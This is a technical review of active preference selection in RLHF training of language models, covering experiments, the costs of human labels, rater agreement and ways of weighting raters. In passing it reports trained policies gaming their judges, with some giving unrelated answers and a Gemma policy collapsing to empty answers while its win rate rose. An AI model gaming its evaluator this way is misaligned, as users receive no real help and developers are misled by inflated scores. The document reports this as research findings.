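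It also seems to contradict the 2024 Gemini Nano experiment, where the live-user rule produced a better final system than pure uncertainty did. The results may differ because different kinds of model learned from the labels. In the Gemini Nano experiment, only a reward model did, and comparisons between two excellent answers are useful to a model that must rank excellent answers. The Pythia policies trained directly on the labelled pairs, and Liu and colleagues suggest that two summaries of similar quality produce only a small update to the policy. Infomax also chose from 100 candidates generated by a model that never improved, so it could waste more queries on poor answers.

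Two rival methods did less well. APL (active preference learning) chooses pairs using the policy's own probabilities instead of an ensemble. It saved many queries on the smallest model but did almost the same as random selection on the largest. XPO, which adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss, helped slightly on the smallest model but did worse than random selection on the larger ones.

These two results changed when GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model as the simulated rater. APL learned fast at first, but random selection overtook it. XPO finished ahead of random selection. The ranking of selection methods can therefore depend on which simulated rater answers the queries.

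### A tenfold saving on a larger model

The largest claimed saving comes from a Google DeepMind team that included three researchers from the Gemini Nano work. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model using 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science, and set aside another 2,000 for tuning and evaluation. Their simulated rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback.

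Each training prompt produced one query, and answers came back in batches of 64. The researchers compared four methods, which they had tuned separately:

| Method | Model that wrote the outputs | Pair sent to the simulated rater | When the policy changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Two random outputs | After all the answers were in |
| Periodic | The policy from the previous round | Two random outputs | Every 25,600 answers, retrained from the start |
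| Online | The current policy | Two random outputs out of sixteen | After every 64 answers |
| Information-directed | The current policy | The most uncertain pair out of sixteen | After every 64 answers |

The information-directed method uses one reward model to train the policy and 100 additional small networks, or heads, to measure uncertainty. Each head includes a random part that training never changes, which helps keep the heads' predictions different where there is no data. The heads add well under 5% to the number of parameters. For the 120 possible pairs of 16 outputs, the system predicts the winner of each pair with all 100 heads. It then sends the rater the pair whose predictions have the highest variance, which is the infomax rule from 2024.

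One prompt asked whether a comment about the water in vegetables was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." A rater's choice between the first two would teach the reward model almost nothing about judging sentiment, but random selection can easily pick such a pair.

The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 answers to match the offline method with 200,000. But this comparison changes several things at once. The offline method labels outputs only from the starting model, while the information-directed method labels outputs from a policy that keeps improving. The information-directed method also trains that policy partly on the outputs the reward model scores highest and lowest.

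The researchers also add a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the training signals of both outputs in a comparison. Before the nudge, an output with a 60% predicted chance of beating its rival gets a signal of $0.6 - 0.5 = +0.1$, and the rival gets $-0.1$. Without the nudge, online training improved the policy for a while and then ruined it, unless the researchers slowed learning down or went back to an earlier version.

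The best evidence on selection is the comparison between the online and information-directed methods. Both drew sixteen outputs from the current policy, used the nudge and updated after every batch, but the online method sent a random pair and the information-directed method sent the most uncertain pair. Their reward models also had different final layers, although the larger design didn't help the other methods. Selection improved the win rate. Asghari and colleagues plot this difference but don't say how many queries selection saved, so the tenfold figure covers all the changes combined, and selection accounts for an unstated part of it.

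The offline baseline is also weak, because large developers have collected comparisons in rounds since 2020, much as the periodic method does. The periodic method did much better than the offline one in this experiment, so a developer who already collects in rounds should expect a saving of less than tenfold.

Switching to the new method would also mean much more frequent updates. At 64 answers per batch, 20,000 answers take 313 batches, and the system can't choose the next batch until the current one has been answered. This causes little delay with a simulated rater, which answers at once, but the system would have to wait for human raters.

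### From tenfold to a thousandfold

Asghari and colleagues also predict that their method would need only a million answers to match offline training on a billion. This thousandfold saving is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12 \left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to the win rate $w$ after $n$ answers, separately for the offline and information-directed methods. The exponent $b$ controls how fast the policy's remaining losses shrink as answers accumulate, and $a$ shifts the curve left or right.

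The two savings imply a ratio between the exponents. Suppose $n$ answers with the new method give the same win rate as $N$ offline answers. Then

$$\left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{new}}}\right)^{-b_{\text{new}}} = \left(\frac{N}{a_{\text{off}}}\right)^{-b_{\text{off}}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{N}{n} \;\propto\; n^{\,b_{\text{new}}/b_{\text{off}} - 1}.$$

From 20,000 to a million answers, $n$ grows by a factor of 50. Over the same range the saving $N/n$ is supposed to grow from 10 to 1,000, a factor of 100. This requires

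$$\frac{b_{\text{new}}}{b_{\text{off}}} = 1 + \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 50} \approx 2.2.$$

For example, if the offline exponent were 0.10, the new method's would be about 0.22. Halving the share of comparisons the policy loses would then take about 1,000 times as many answers offline, but 23 times as many with the new method.

The forecast is very sensitive to this ratio. With the same tenfold saving at 20,000 answers, the saving at a million answers is about 230-fold if the ratio is 1.8 and about 70-fold if it is 1.5. If the exponents were equal, the saving would stay tenfold.

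The forecast of a thousandfold saving also goes far beyond the data, whereas the tenfold saving was measured in simulation. With one query for each training prompt, the experiment had at most 200,000 answers per method. A million is five times that many, and a billion is 5,000 times. The formula, which nobody has checked at that scale, assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison against the starting model, but all the curves in the Gemini Nano experiment levelled off. Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed this to the limited capacity of their reward models, which a larger model might avoid. But if the new method levelled off before a million answers, the saving would be smaller than predicted.

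### When random pairs do as well or better

In April 2026, another group reported almost the opposite in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues). They trained four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. The prompts tested harmlessness, helpfulness or general instruction-following. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers in a public dataset, then trained with online DPO on either random or selected pairs. The researchers ran every combination three times.

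The experiments used six simulated raters: a small and fairly weak reward model based on DeBERTa; Skywork, a strong reward model with 8 billion parameters; Beaver, a reward model for safety; and three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5. The model that labelled the pairs also judged the finished policy.

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of task, judge and model. With GPT-5 as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its starting version 54.7% of the time after training on random pairs and 49.0% after training on selected ones, which is no improvement. The two smaller versions of GPT-5 gave similar results. The largest gaps in favour of selected pairs came with the DeBERTa and Beaver judges, where some runs on random pairs had gone badly wrong.

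Selection was also slow. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds without it.

Oh and colleagues tested for side effects with seven standard benchmarks of general ability. On harmlessness with the Beaver judge, the Gemma model lost an average of 9.6 percentage points of accuracy with random pairs, though some runs collapsed and others were fine. It lost almost nothing with selected pairs. They suggest that selection may help prevent such collapses in fragile models. Their results on general instructions make this doubtful, since the Llama model with the DeBERTa judge lost 9.4 points with selected pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones.

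Their explanation for the main result is that modern language models have already learned a great deal when preference training starts, so nearly any pair of outputs is useful and selection can add little. They acknowledge that they tested no model above 7 billion parameters, used prompts from only two datasets, and tried only one selection rule.

That last limit matters most, because the rule is a version of APL and works very differently from the ensemble rules. The rule first picks the prompts for which the policy's answers are least predictable. The formula as written adds up the unpredictability of every token, so it probably favours prompts with long answers. From the chosen prompts, the rule then takes the pairs with the largest gap between the scores implied by the policy's probabilities.

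A large gap means the policy already has a clear favourite. If the gap is 3, the implied chance that the favourite wins is 95%. If the policy is any good, the rater should agree with it most of the time, and DPO then makes only a small update. When the rater disagrees, the update is large, but disagreements will be rare, and with human raters some of them will be mistakes.

The rule has only one set of scores, so it can't detect when there is little evidence about a pair. An ensemble can, because its members disagree on such pairs. The experiment is therefore good evidence against this version of APL, but much weaker evidence against active selection in general.

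### Two other methods from 2026

Singhal and colleagues tested ensemble-based selection on similarly capable models. Their method sends a prompt to the outside judge only when the ensemble's members disagree about the best answer. The table gives final length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the number of outside labels in brackets. A different language model from the one that labelled the training pairs judged this benchmark, so the policies couldn't score well just by suiting the labelling model.

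| Starting model | Before training | Random pairs | Method of Liu and colleagues | Method of Singhal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 29.7% | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 10.1% | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 8.1% | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |

Both active methods beat random pairs on all three models with far fewer outside labels, though they also trained on labels from their own ensembles. The 8-billion-parameter result and all the figures for random pairs come from single runs. The smallest model reached 10.2% with random pairs before falling back later in training, so the final gap overstates the difference for that model.

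An ablation on the smallest model separated the effect of selection from that of these extra labels. The researchers sent the same share of prompts to the outside judge but chose them at random, leaving the rest of the method unchanged, including the ensemble's own labels. Over three runs, choosing prompts by disagreement gave a higher average win rate at every label budget the two versions shared. This is unusually direct evidence that selection itself helps, although it concerns the choice of prompts more than the choice of outputs.

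A developer can also change what the policy writes instead of how pairs are chosen. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus to the DPO objective for outputs unlike those raters have already compared. Each query pairs an output from the current policy with one from a slightly older version, with no search for the most informative pair.

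The bonus is meant to keep the policy from ruling out outputs too soon on little evidence. Suppose a few early labels have lowered an output's implied score to −3. The bonus passes this score through the logistic function, whose slope at −3 is only 0.05, so it does little to raise the output again. If raters have seen few similar outputs, the method adds an allowance for uncertainty to the score before applying the function. An allowance of 2 moves the score to −1, where the slope is 0.20, which makes the upward effect about four times as strong. Zhang and colleagues report consistent improvements over strong rival methods.

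### Why the results disagree

The two main results from spring 2026 use different baselines. Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold saving against a policy trained only on comparisons of the starting model's outputs. Oh and colleagues compared selected pairs with random pairs, both drawn from the current policy's outputs. The tenfold saving therefore includes the benefit of using fresh outputs and greatly overstates the value of selection alone.

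The results are also in different units. Suppose offline training follows the fitted curve with an exponent of 0.10, and the policy still loses 30% of its comparisons after 20,000 answers. With ten times as many answers, it would lose about 24%. A method that reaches 24% with the original 20,000 answers saves 90% of the labels, but its win rate at the same budget is only 6 points higher. The difference in units can't completely reconcile the two papers, because random selection was ahead by 3 to 19 points with the GPT-5 judges.

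The strength of the starting model explains less than Oh and colleagues suggest. Ensemble-based methods helped both Gemma (9 billion parameters) and Llama (8 billion), which are larger than any model Oh and colleagues tested. The experiments on Pythia are more informative, because Liu and colleagues ran both kinds of selection rule on the same models. As the model grew, APL lost its advantage over random pairs, but the ensemble method did not. As models get stronger, weak selection rules may therefore stop helping before better ones do. The obvious way to check is to compare the two kinds of rule on the models from the April paper, but no one has published that comparison.

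The candidate pool matters because a selection rule can only choose from what the policy writes. If all sixteen outputs say nearly the same thing, the most uncertain pair is hardly better than a random one. A larger pool offers more to choose from, but also more bad outputs on which to waste queries. Infomax had trouble with 100 outputs from an unchanging model and worked well with sixteen from an improving one. Because both the pool size and the model differed between those experiments, the better result can't be attributed to either change alone.

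How the selected pairs are used in training probably matters too. In the April experiment, the policy learned directly and only from the selected pairs, so an unusual selection gave it an unusual training set. In the Gemma experiment, the selected pairs trained a reward model, which then guided the policy on many other outputs, including some for prompts that had no labels yet. A pair can be informative about raters' preferences without being a good example for the policy to imitate. Asghari and colleagues also tried methods without a reward model but couldn't make them competitive.

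Finally, the judge limits how much a test can show. With the weak DeBERTa judge, policies trained on random pairs and policies trained on selected pairs both often had win rates above 90%, which left little room for a difference between them. Some of those policies had learned to exploit the judge and gave answers unrelated to the question.

### What a simulated rater can show

In the experiments on Gemini Nano, Pythia and Gemma, and in those by Oh and colleagues and Singhal and colleagues, a model answered every query. A simulated rater answers immediately, costs little and applies the same standard to every method. Researchers can repeat a run with a different random seed without buying new labels from people. They can also read off the exact probability that one output would win, so they need fewer test prompts to measure a policy's quality.

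Researchers usually build a simulated rater from real comparisons. Dwaracherla and colleagues fitted theirs to Anthropic's public data, and it picked the preferred response in about 75% of held-out test comparisons. They made it much larger than the learner's reward model because people's preferences are presumably more complicated than anything the learner can represent.

Their rater is also inconsistent by design. It draws each winner at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so when it sees the same pair twice, it gives the same answer only 62% of the time on average, about what would happen if one output in every pair had a 75% chance of winning. The researchers intended this to represent differences between people, since one person would probably answer more consistently.

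The reward models that labelled pairs for Liu and colleagues and Singhal and colleagues always chose the output with the higher score, even if the difference was tiny. This could favour active selection, because a rule that seeks out uncertain pairs may select many close ones, on which human answers are less reliable.

The simulated raters for Gemini Nano and Gemma have a different advantage over people in that they follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The learner's reward model also assumes Bradley-Terry, so it correctly describes how the simulated answers are generated. People follow the model only approximately, and disagreement within an ensemble can't reveal this error when every member makes the same assumption.

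A more serious problem is that active selection favors unusual pairs. A simulated rater is trained on comparisons of ordinary outputs, so its answers about unusual ones are partly guesses. Those guesses still count as correct in the experiment, because the same model normally judges the finished policy. The learner may then score well for quickly learning the simulated rater's mistakes.

Oh and colleagues give an extreme example of such mistakes. When they trained Gemma with the Beaver judge, its answers averaged about 206 characters at first, but after 500 steps all sixteen sampled answers were empty. Even so, the win rate had risen above 70%. A safety model may well rate an empty answer above a risky one, but a person who had asked for help would not.

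These experiments show how fast a method learns the preferences of a particular model. This is useful for comparing selection rules, since a rule that can't beat random pairs with a tireless and consistent rater is unlikely to do so with people. If a rule needs fewer comparisons in simulation, that is weaker evidence that it will need fewer with people, and a developer shouldn't plan a labelling budget around it.

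The contractors in the 2017 campaign answered actively selected queries throughout, but Christiano and colleagues used a program's answers when they compared active selection with random choice. Their human results therefore show that a system can learn from actively selected queries, but not whether random ones would have worked as well. Singhal and colleagues describe paid annotators as the common research setting for this kind of work, but leave a test with real human feedback to future research.

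A fair trial with people would train two policies from the same starting model, one on selected pairs and one on random pairs from its own current outputs. The same raters should judge both sets of queries in mixed order, so that neither policy gets more careful raters or better times of day. The researchers would need to record both the number of answers and the time spent on each, because selected pairs might take longer to judge. Other raters should then compare the finished policies. A thousand such judgments would measure the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. The trial would still need several training runs of each kind, since Ziegler and colleagues found that two runs with human labels can differ a good deal by chance.

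## Measurements: price, error and disagreement among raters

Active selection saves queries, but it takes engineering time and can slow collection. Whether a developer gains from it depends on the price of a comparison and how often raters give a useful answer, which can't be measured with simulated raters.

### What a comparison costs

As of 2026, Lambert puts the price of one human comparison at about 1 dollar or more, and sometimes above 10 dollars per prompt. A label from an AI model such as GPT-4o costs less than one cent. These are a practitioner's rough figures and not the result of a survey. They imply the following bills, in dollars:

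| Comparisons | People, at 1 dollar | People, at 10 dollars | AI model, at 1 cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 200 |
| 200,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000 |

Asghari and colleagues' tenfold reduction, from 200,000 comparisons to 20,000, would save 180,000 dollars at the low human price, 1.8 million dollars at the high one, and less than 1,800 dollars with AI labels.

Suppose, for illustration, that building and testing a selection system takes one engineer six months and costs 150,000 dollars. To recover that cost, the system must save 150,000 comparisons at 1 dollar each, 15,000 at 10 dollars each, or 15 million AI-labeled comparisons at 1 cent each.

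A developer who already collects fresh comparisons in rounds would save less, perhaps going from 40,000 random pairs to 20,000 selected ones. That would save $20,000 at the low price, which wouldn't cover the cost of the engineer, and $200,000 at the high price, which would. So active selection is most worth the money when the answers come from expensive specialists, or when a company can reuse the same system in many campaigns.

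Contracts can delay the saving from using fewer queries. Lambert describes a contract of roughly 500,000 dollars over about six weeks. Some teams find out late in a contract that their model isn't improving but have to keep collecting data. A developer who discovers in week three that half the queries would be enough may therefore save nothing until the next contract. Buyers also expect to discard more of the early batches because of poor quality. If a buyer discards a fifth of the comparisons, each usable one costs 25% more than the contract's price per comparison.

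Collecting human answers also takes time. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), contractors labelled a new set of clips about every six hours during training. At that pace, the 313 small batches that Asghari and colleagues' method needs for 20,000 answers would take 78 days. Larger batches would shorten this, but the method would then choose each query using older information.

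Most of the difference in price between tasks probably comes from the time raters spend reading or watching. Ibarz and colleagues assumed 750 labels an hour for clips lasting 1.7 seconds, or about five seconds per label. At 15 dollars an hour, each label costs 2 cents. When Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2, the average conversation grew from about 550 tokens in the first batch to about 1,000 in the last. A thousand tokens is around 750 words, or three minutes of reading, which costs 75 cents at the same wage before the vendor adds its margin. Comparisons get more expensive as people ask models for longer work.

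### Slips and differences of view

The contractors in the Atari experiments got 5 to 10% of their answers wrong. To measure the effect of such errors, Ibarz and colleagues had a program answer the queries from the true game score, then made it answer wrongly at various rates. Error rates of 5 to 10% had little effect in most games but did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that few pairs of clips contain any useful information.

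Yet the contractors' answers produced clearly worse players than the program's answers in Pong and Breakout too, and slips at that rate don't explain it. The contractors had a different goal from the games' designers. They cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the player could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and taking an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although deaths don't affect the game score, and the player became passive. Ibarz and colleagues had only one run per game with human answers for this analysis, but the contractors' preference also shows up in the reward model, which fits the game score badly in all three games.

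Text has no built-in score as a game does, so researchers usually report how often two raters agree. Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same vendors without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Two years earlier, OpenAI researchers comparing summaries had agreed with each other 73% of the time. At Anthropic in 2022, researchers agreed with crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

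Using experts doesn't obviously raise these agreement rates. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI had experienced professionals compare work from their own occupations, and they agreed with each other 71% of the time. The graders could also call a tie, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the others, but it doesn't suggest that paying for specialists eliminates disagreement.

An agreement rate is not an accuracy rate. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each rater finds it independently with probability $p$. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

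$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Agreement of 72.6% then means that each rater is right about 84% of the time, and agreement of 63% means about 75%.

The same 72.6% agreement could also arise without any mistakes by raters. Suppose people are unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 55%. Two raters would then agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which again gives about 73%. Better instructions and more careful raters would help with disagreement caused by mistakes, but where people's preferences differ, the developer has to decide whose preference the model should follow.

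Asking the same people the same questions again after a few weeks would help tell these cases apart. Raters would repeat their earlier answer 72.6% of the time if all the disagreement came from independent slips, and nearly always if it all came from differences of view. Five hundred repeated questions would measure the repeat rate to within about 2 percentage points and cost 500 dollars at the low price. Both causes probably contribute, in proportions that depend on the task.

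This also affects how to interpret a reward model's accuracy. With agreement of 72.6%, even a perfect predictor of raters' choices could match a single rater no more than 84% of the time if all the disagreement comes from slips, and no more than 73% if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted those four groups' choices with 72.4% accuracy. If the questions were similar to those behind the agreement figure, the models' accuracy was between 0.2 and 11 percentage points below the highest possible.

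The reward models' accuracy fell only slightly, to 69.6%, for raters in the group left out, so most of what the models learned was common to the whole team. This is some evidence that those 40 people didn't differ greatly in their views, though they could still differ greatly from everyone else.

### Near-ties

Comparisons get harder as models get better. Meta asked Llama 2's raters to say how much better their chosen answer was. Over 14 batches of comparisons, the share of pairs where raters called it "negligibly better" or were unsure rose sharply, while the share with a significantly better answer fell. Meta had been improving the model between batches, so raters increasingly had to choose between two good answers.

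Raters agreed with each other less when the two answers were close in quality. Meta's reward model for helpfulness was also less accurate on these pairs. It predicted the rater's choice for 81% of the test pairs in which one answer was significantly better, 68% where it was better, 61% where it was slightly better, and 55%, barely above guessing, where the difference was negligible or the rater was unsure.

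A developer who selects uncertain pairs may end up favoring pairs whose answers are equally good. A reward model that has correctly learned that two answers are equally good gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, the most uncertain prediction possible. Under a rule that selects predictions near 50%, that pair will go to a person, who will choose more or less at random.

The remedy is to separate two sources of uncertainty. Let $p_i$ be the chance that member $i$ of an ensemble of $n$ reward models gives to the first output, and let $\bar p$ be the average. The uncertainty about the rater's answer is then

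$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) \;=\; \frac1n\sum_{i} p_i(1-p_i) \;+\; \frac1n\sum_{i} (p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

The first term on the right is rater noise, the randomness that each member predicts in the answer. The second is the disagreement between members. If two members both predict 50%, the terms are 0.25 and 0. If one predicts 10% and the other 90%, they are 0.09 and 0.16. The total is 0.25 in both cases, but the answer can show which member is wrong only in the second. Christiano, Liu, Asghari and their colleagues all select comparisons by the second term.

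*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) reports the same problem with a different kind of feedback. Simulated trainers told a game-playing program whether single actions were right or wrong, and the program requested feedback on the actions whose merit was most uncertain. On a Frozen Lake map that forced the player through several narrow gates, total performance over training was 38% higher with this rule than with random queries. In a taxi game with many good routes, the two methods performed almost equally. Erskine and colleagues suggest that when several actions are equally acceptable, uncertainty about which is best can be high even though the choice hardly matters.

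A rule that selects pairs by ensemble disagreement may still pick two equally good answers early in training, because the ensemble hasn't yet learned that they are equal. Suppose half the ensemble's members predict a 30% chance that a rater will prefer the first answer, and the other half predict 70%. A forced choice favours one half or the other, though both are wrong, and it takes many such choices before the members settle on 50%. If the rater can answer "about the same", one reply is evidence against both halves. Developers who discard ties or weak preferences therefore lose information that the rule could use to stop selecting similar pairs.

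The ensemble also needs to account for rater error. In the example with predictions of 10% and 90%, suppose that the pair consists of two long legal arguments and that raters answer at random 40% of the time because they can't follow them. The two members' predictions that a rater will choose the first output then become 26% and 74%, and the disagreement term drops from 0.16 to 0.058. The pair is worth about a third of the value the rule assigns it. A developer could correct for this by estimating error rates separately for different kinds of question, which requires some repeated answers.

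Ibarz and colleagues tried the ensemble rule from the 2017 Atari work but dropped it because it did no better than choosing clips at random and slowed updates to the reward model. They don't say why it failed. Near-ties could be part of the reason, but an ensemble of three, as in 2017, gives estimates so rough that they could explain the failure on their own.

### One answer per pair or three

If raters make mistakes, a developer can ask several of them about the same pair and take the majority view. With a fixed budget, that means fewer pairs. Suppose the developer can afford 3,000 answers and raters are right 75% of the time, which is roughly what the agreement rate at Anthropic implies if all disagreement is slips. The options are 3,000 pairs with one answer each or 1,000 pairs with three. A majority of three is right with probability

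$$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 \approx 84\%.$$

To compare 3,000 labels at 75% with 1,000 at 84%, we can count bits of information. An answer that is always right settles which of two outputs is better and is worth one bit. An answer that is right with probability $p$ is worth

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which is 0.189 for 75% and 0.375 for 84%. Spreading the answers out therefore yields about 566 bits, and taking majority votes about 375.

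Part of the loss comes from discarding the vote count. A unanimous vote is right 96% of the time and a split vote only 75%, so a developer who records which votes were split keeps about 446 bits of information. That is still 21% less than 3,000 separate pairs would give. The rest of the loss comes from asking people to confirm what earlier answers already made likely. The second answer on a pair adds 76% as much information as the first, and the third adds 61%.

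A cheaper way to repeat comparisons is to ask two raters about each pair, and a third only when they disagree. Each pair takes 2.4 answers on average, so the budget covers about 1,260 pairs, still with 84% accuracy. If the developer also records which pairs needed a third rater, the labels provide about 509 bits of information in total.

All this assumes that raters make independent errors, that every pair is equally useful, that new pairs cost nothing to generate, and that the reward model allows for mistakes in its labels. The second assumption is the least plausible under active selection, which relies on some pairs being more useful than others. On the figures above, buying a second answer to the best pair is better than buying a first answer to a new pair if the new pair is less than about three quarters as useful. A selection rule can take this into account by treating a repeated comparison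 as another candidate query.

Repetition also loses very little information when raters are bad. If they are right only 60% of the time, three answers to one pair carry 96% as much information as single answers to three pairs, provided the developer keeps the vote counts. Repetition makes sense for questions that developers reuse, such as those for testing new raters or comparing finished models, because a wrong answer does damage each time the question is used. A developer who has only 500 difficult medical cases has no new pairs to label, so any extra answers must go to the same pairs.

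If raters disagree because their preferences differ, majority voting distorts the data. Suppose 75% of people prefer the gentle answer and 25% the blunt one. With one rater per pair, the gentle answer wins 75% of the time and the Bradley-Terry gap is 1.10. With a majority vote of three raters, it wins 84% of the time and the gap is 1.69. The reward model then overstates how strongly people prefer gentle answers, and the developer pays three times as much per pair.

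### Weighting raters by reliability

A majority vote gives careful and careless raters equal weight. If raters make errors independently, the pattern of agreement among them is enough to identify the careful ones and weight votes properly, even when nobody knows the right answers.

Take three raters who are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time. The developer doesn't know this, but can see that the first two agree on 74% of pairs, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. Define a rater's skill as $s = 2p - 1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. With independent errors, twice the agreement rate minus one equals the product of the two skills, so

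$$s_1 s_2 = 0.48, \qquad s_1 s_3 = 0.16, \qquad s_2 s_3 = 0.12.$$

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $s_1^2 = 0.64$. The first rater's skill is therefore 0.8, which corresponds to being right 90% of the time, and the other two follow. (The equations hold equally well if all three skills are negative. The developer has to assume that most raters are better than chance.)

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applied this idea to larger crowds. Every rater answers every query, and the system computes the covariance matrix of the answers, which measures how much each pair of raters' answers vary together. The matrix's leading eigenvector gives each rater a weight that reflects their estimated skill, and the weighted vote becomes the training label. Statisticians published this weighting method in 2014, and it has no settings to tune.

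Chhan and colleagues tested weighted voting on a simulated walking robot with 300 random crowds of 7, 11 or 15 simulated raters. Most raters had error rates between 15 and 40%, close to the 12 to 37% that an earlier experiment had measured in people. Weighted votes had fewer errors than majority votes in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than 4 percentage points, and had fewer errors than the best single rater in nearly every crowd. The gain over majority voting was larger when raters differed more in skill, as one would expect, since equally skilled raters should all get the same weight.

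They then trained robots on three tasks with a crowd in which weighting cut errors by about 4 points. With weighting, the robots learned better than with majority votes on all three tasks, and on two of them nearly as well as with perfect labels. The difference between weighting and majority votes was small with a crowd in which weighting hardly reduced errors. The averages leave out the two best and two worst of ten runs, so they don't show how often training goes badly wrong.

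The method can also reveal a minority with different goals. In one simulation, 11 raters wanted a hopping robot to move forward and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the weights separated the two groups cleanly at about zero. With 150 raters, a standard clustering method found the two groups without being given the number of groups, and separate votes within each group had error rates of about 1% or less. Later, when the robot had learned to do both at once, the groups agreed about which behaviour was better and the weights no longer separated them.

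A developer who uses the weights without checking them will treat this minority unfairly, because a weight below zero counts a vote for one output as a vote for the other. That is sensible for a rater who has mixed up the buttons, but not for one who wants the robot to jump. The calculation is the same in both cases, so a person has to look at what the low-weight raters are choosing to tell the cases apart.

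The bigger practical obstacle is that every rater has to answer every query. With 15 raters, 20,000 pairs would require 300,000 answers. A developer could instead give all the raters the same 200 pairs, which would take 3,000 answers and be enough to estimate each agreement rate to within about 3 percentage points. The remaining pairs would get one answer each. The reward model could then assume a different error rate for each rater, whereas Christiano and colleagues assumed that every rater answers at random 10% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues already used a shared pool of questions to check raters, so this would require little change to existing practice.

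Erskine and colleagues estimate reliability during training. Their program alternates between guessing which actions are right, given its current view of the trainers, and judging the trainers by how well they match those guesses. A trainer who is right with probability $C$ contributes $\log\frac{C}{1-C}$ to the evidence for a verdict. In their main experiments the four simulated trainers were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time, and the contributions are 2.20, 1.39, 0.41 and −0.85. If the best trainer says an action is right and the other three say it is wrong, the total in favour is

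$$2.20 - 1.39 - 0.41 + 0.85 = 1.25,$$

so the action is right with a probability of about 78%, despite the vote of three to one against it. The fourth trainer is wrong so often that the objection counts in the action's favour.

In a test with a simplified Pac-Man game, a program that assumed feedback was 80% reliable did badly when the true figure was 60%, 40% or 20%. A program that estimated the reliability did well in every case, though not as well as one given the correct figure in advance. The estimating program also did well in a medical simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of some preclinical trials, where it used uncertainty to choose which actions to ask about. It kept a virtual diabetic adult's blood sugar in the healthy range 89% of the time, compared with 80% when it asked about random actions and 61% without feedback from trainers.

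These programs also received the true reward from the game or simulator, which gave them independent evidence about which raters were right. With text, a chatbot developer can usually check a rater only against other raters. Neither group of researchers has yet tested its method with people.

### Whose preferences the answers represent

Reliable raters may still not represent the wider public. The contractors whom Ouyang and colleagues hired for InstructGPT were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and more than 96% of the training text was in English. Raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had, but they came from the same vendors, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

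Collecting more comparisons can't make up for having too few raters. About 20 people supplied most of Anthropic's Mechanical Turk data in 2022. Suppose 30% of the public prefers blunt answers. In a random group of 20 people, the share who do will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, and collecting another 100,000 comparisons from the same 20 won't reduce that error. With 1,500 people, it falls to about 1 point. These estimates are optimistic because they assume random sampling, and people who sign up for labelling work are not a random sample of any wider population.

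*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to gather feedback from a broader range of people. It contains feedback on 21 language models from 1,500 people in 75 countries, including samples that the researchers built to resemble the British and American populations. They concluded that it matters which people set the standard for a model's behaviour.

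The choice of raters matters most for training when two answers are nearly tied, and near-ties become more common as models improve. If 10% of paid raters and 30% of the public prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, using a representative sample of the public instead of paid raters lowers the gentle answer's lead from 2.2 points to 0.85 on the Bradley-Terry scale, but the gentle answer still wins. If the figures are 40% and 60%, the same switch makes the blunt answer win.

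Developers with a representative sample of raters must still decide how to handle disagreement. If the raters split 70 to 30, the policy will still mostly write what the 70% want. Instructions can also cancel out the benefit of a better sample. Lambert asks whether professional raters follow the instructions or their own values, and whether labelling all day changes their preferences. If they follow the instructions closely, a developer who gives a long rulebook to a perfectly representative sample will mostly learn how well people can apply the rulebook.

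### When raters ask a chatbot

A rater who earns a dollar for a comparison can get an answer from a chatbot for less than a cent. If the rater submits that answer, the developer pays the human price for an AI label without knowing which model supplied it or what the rater asked the model.

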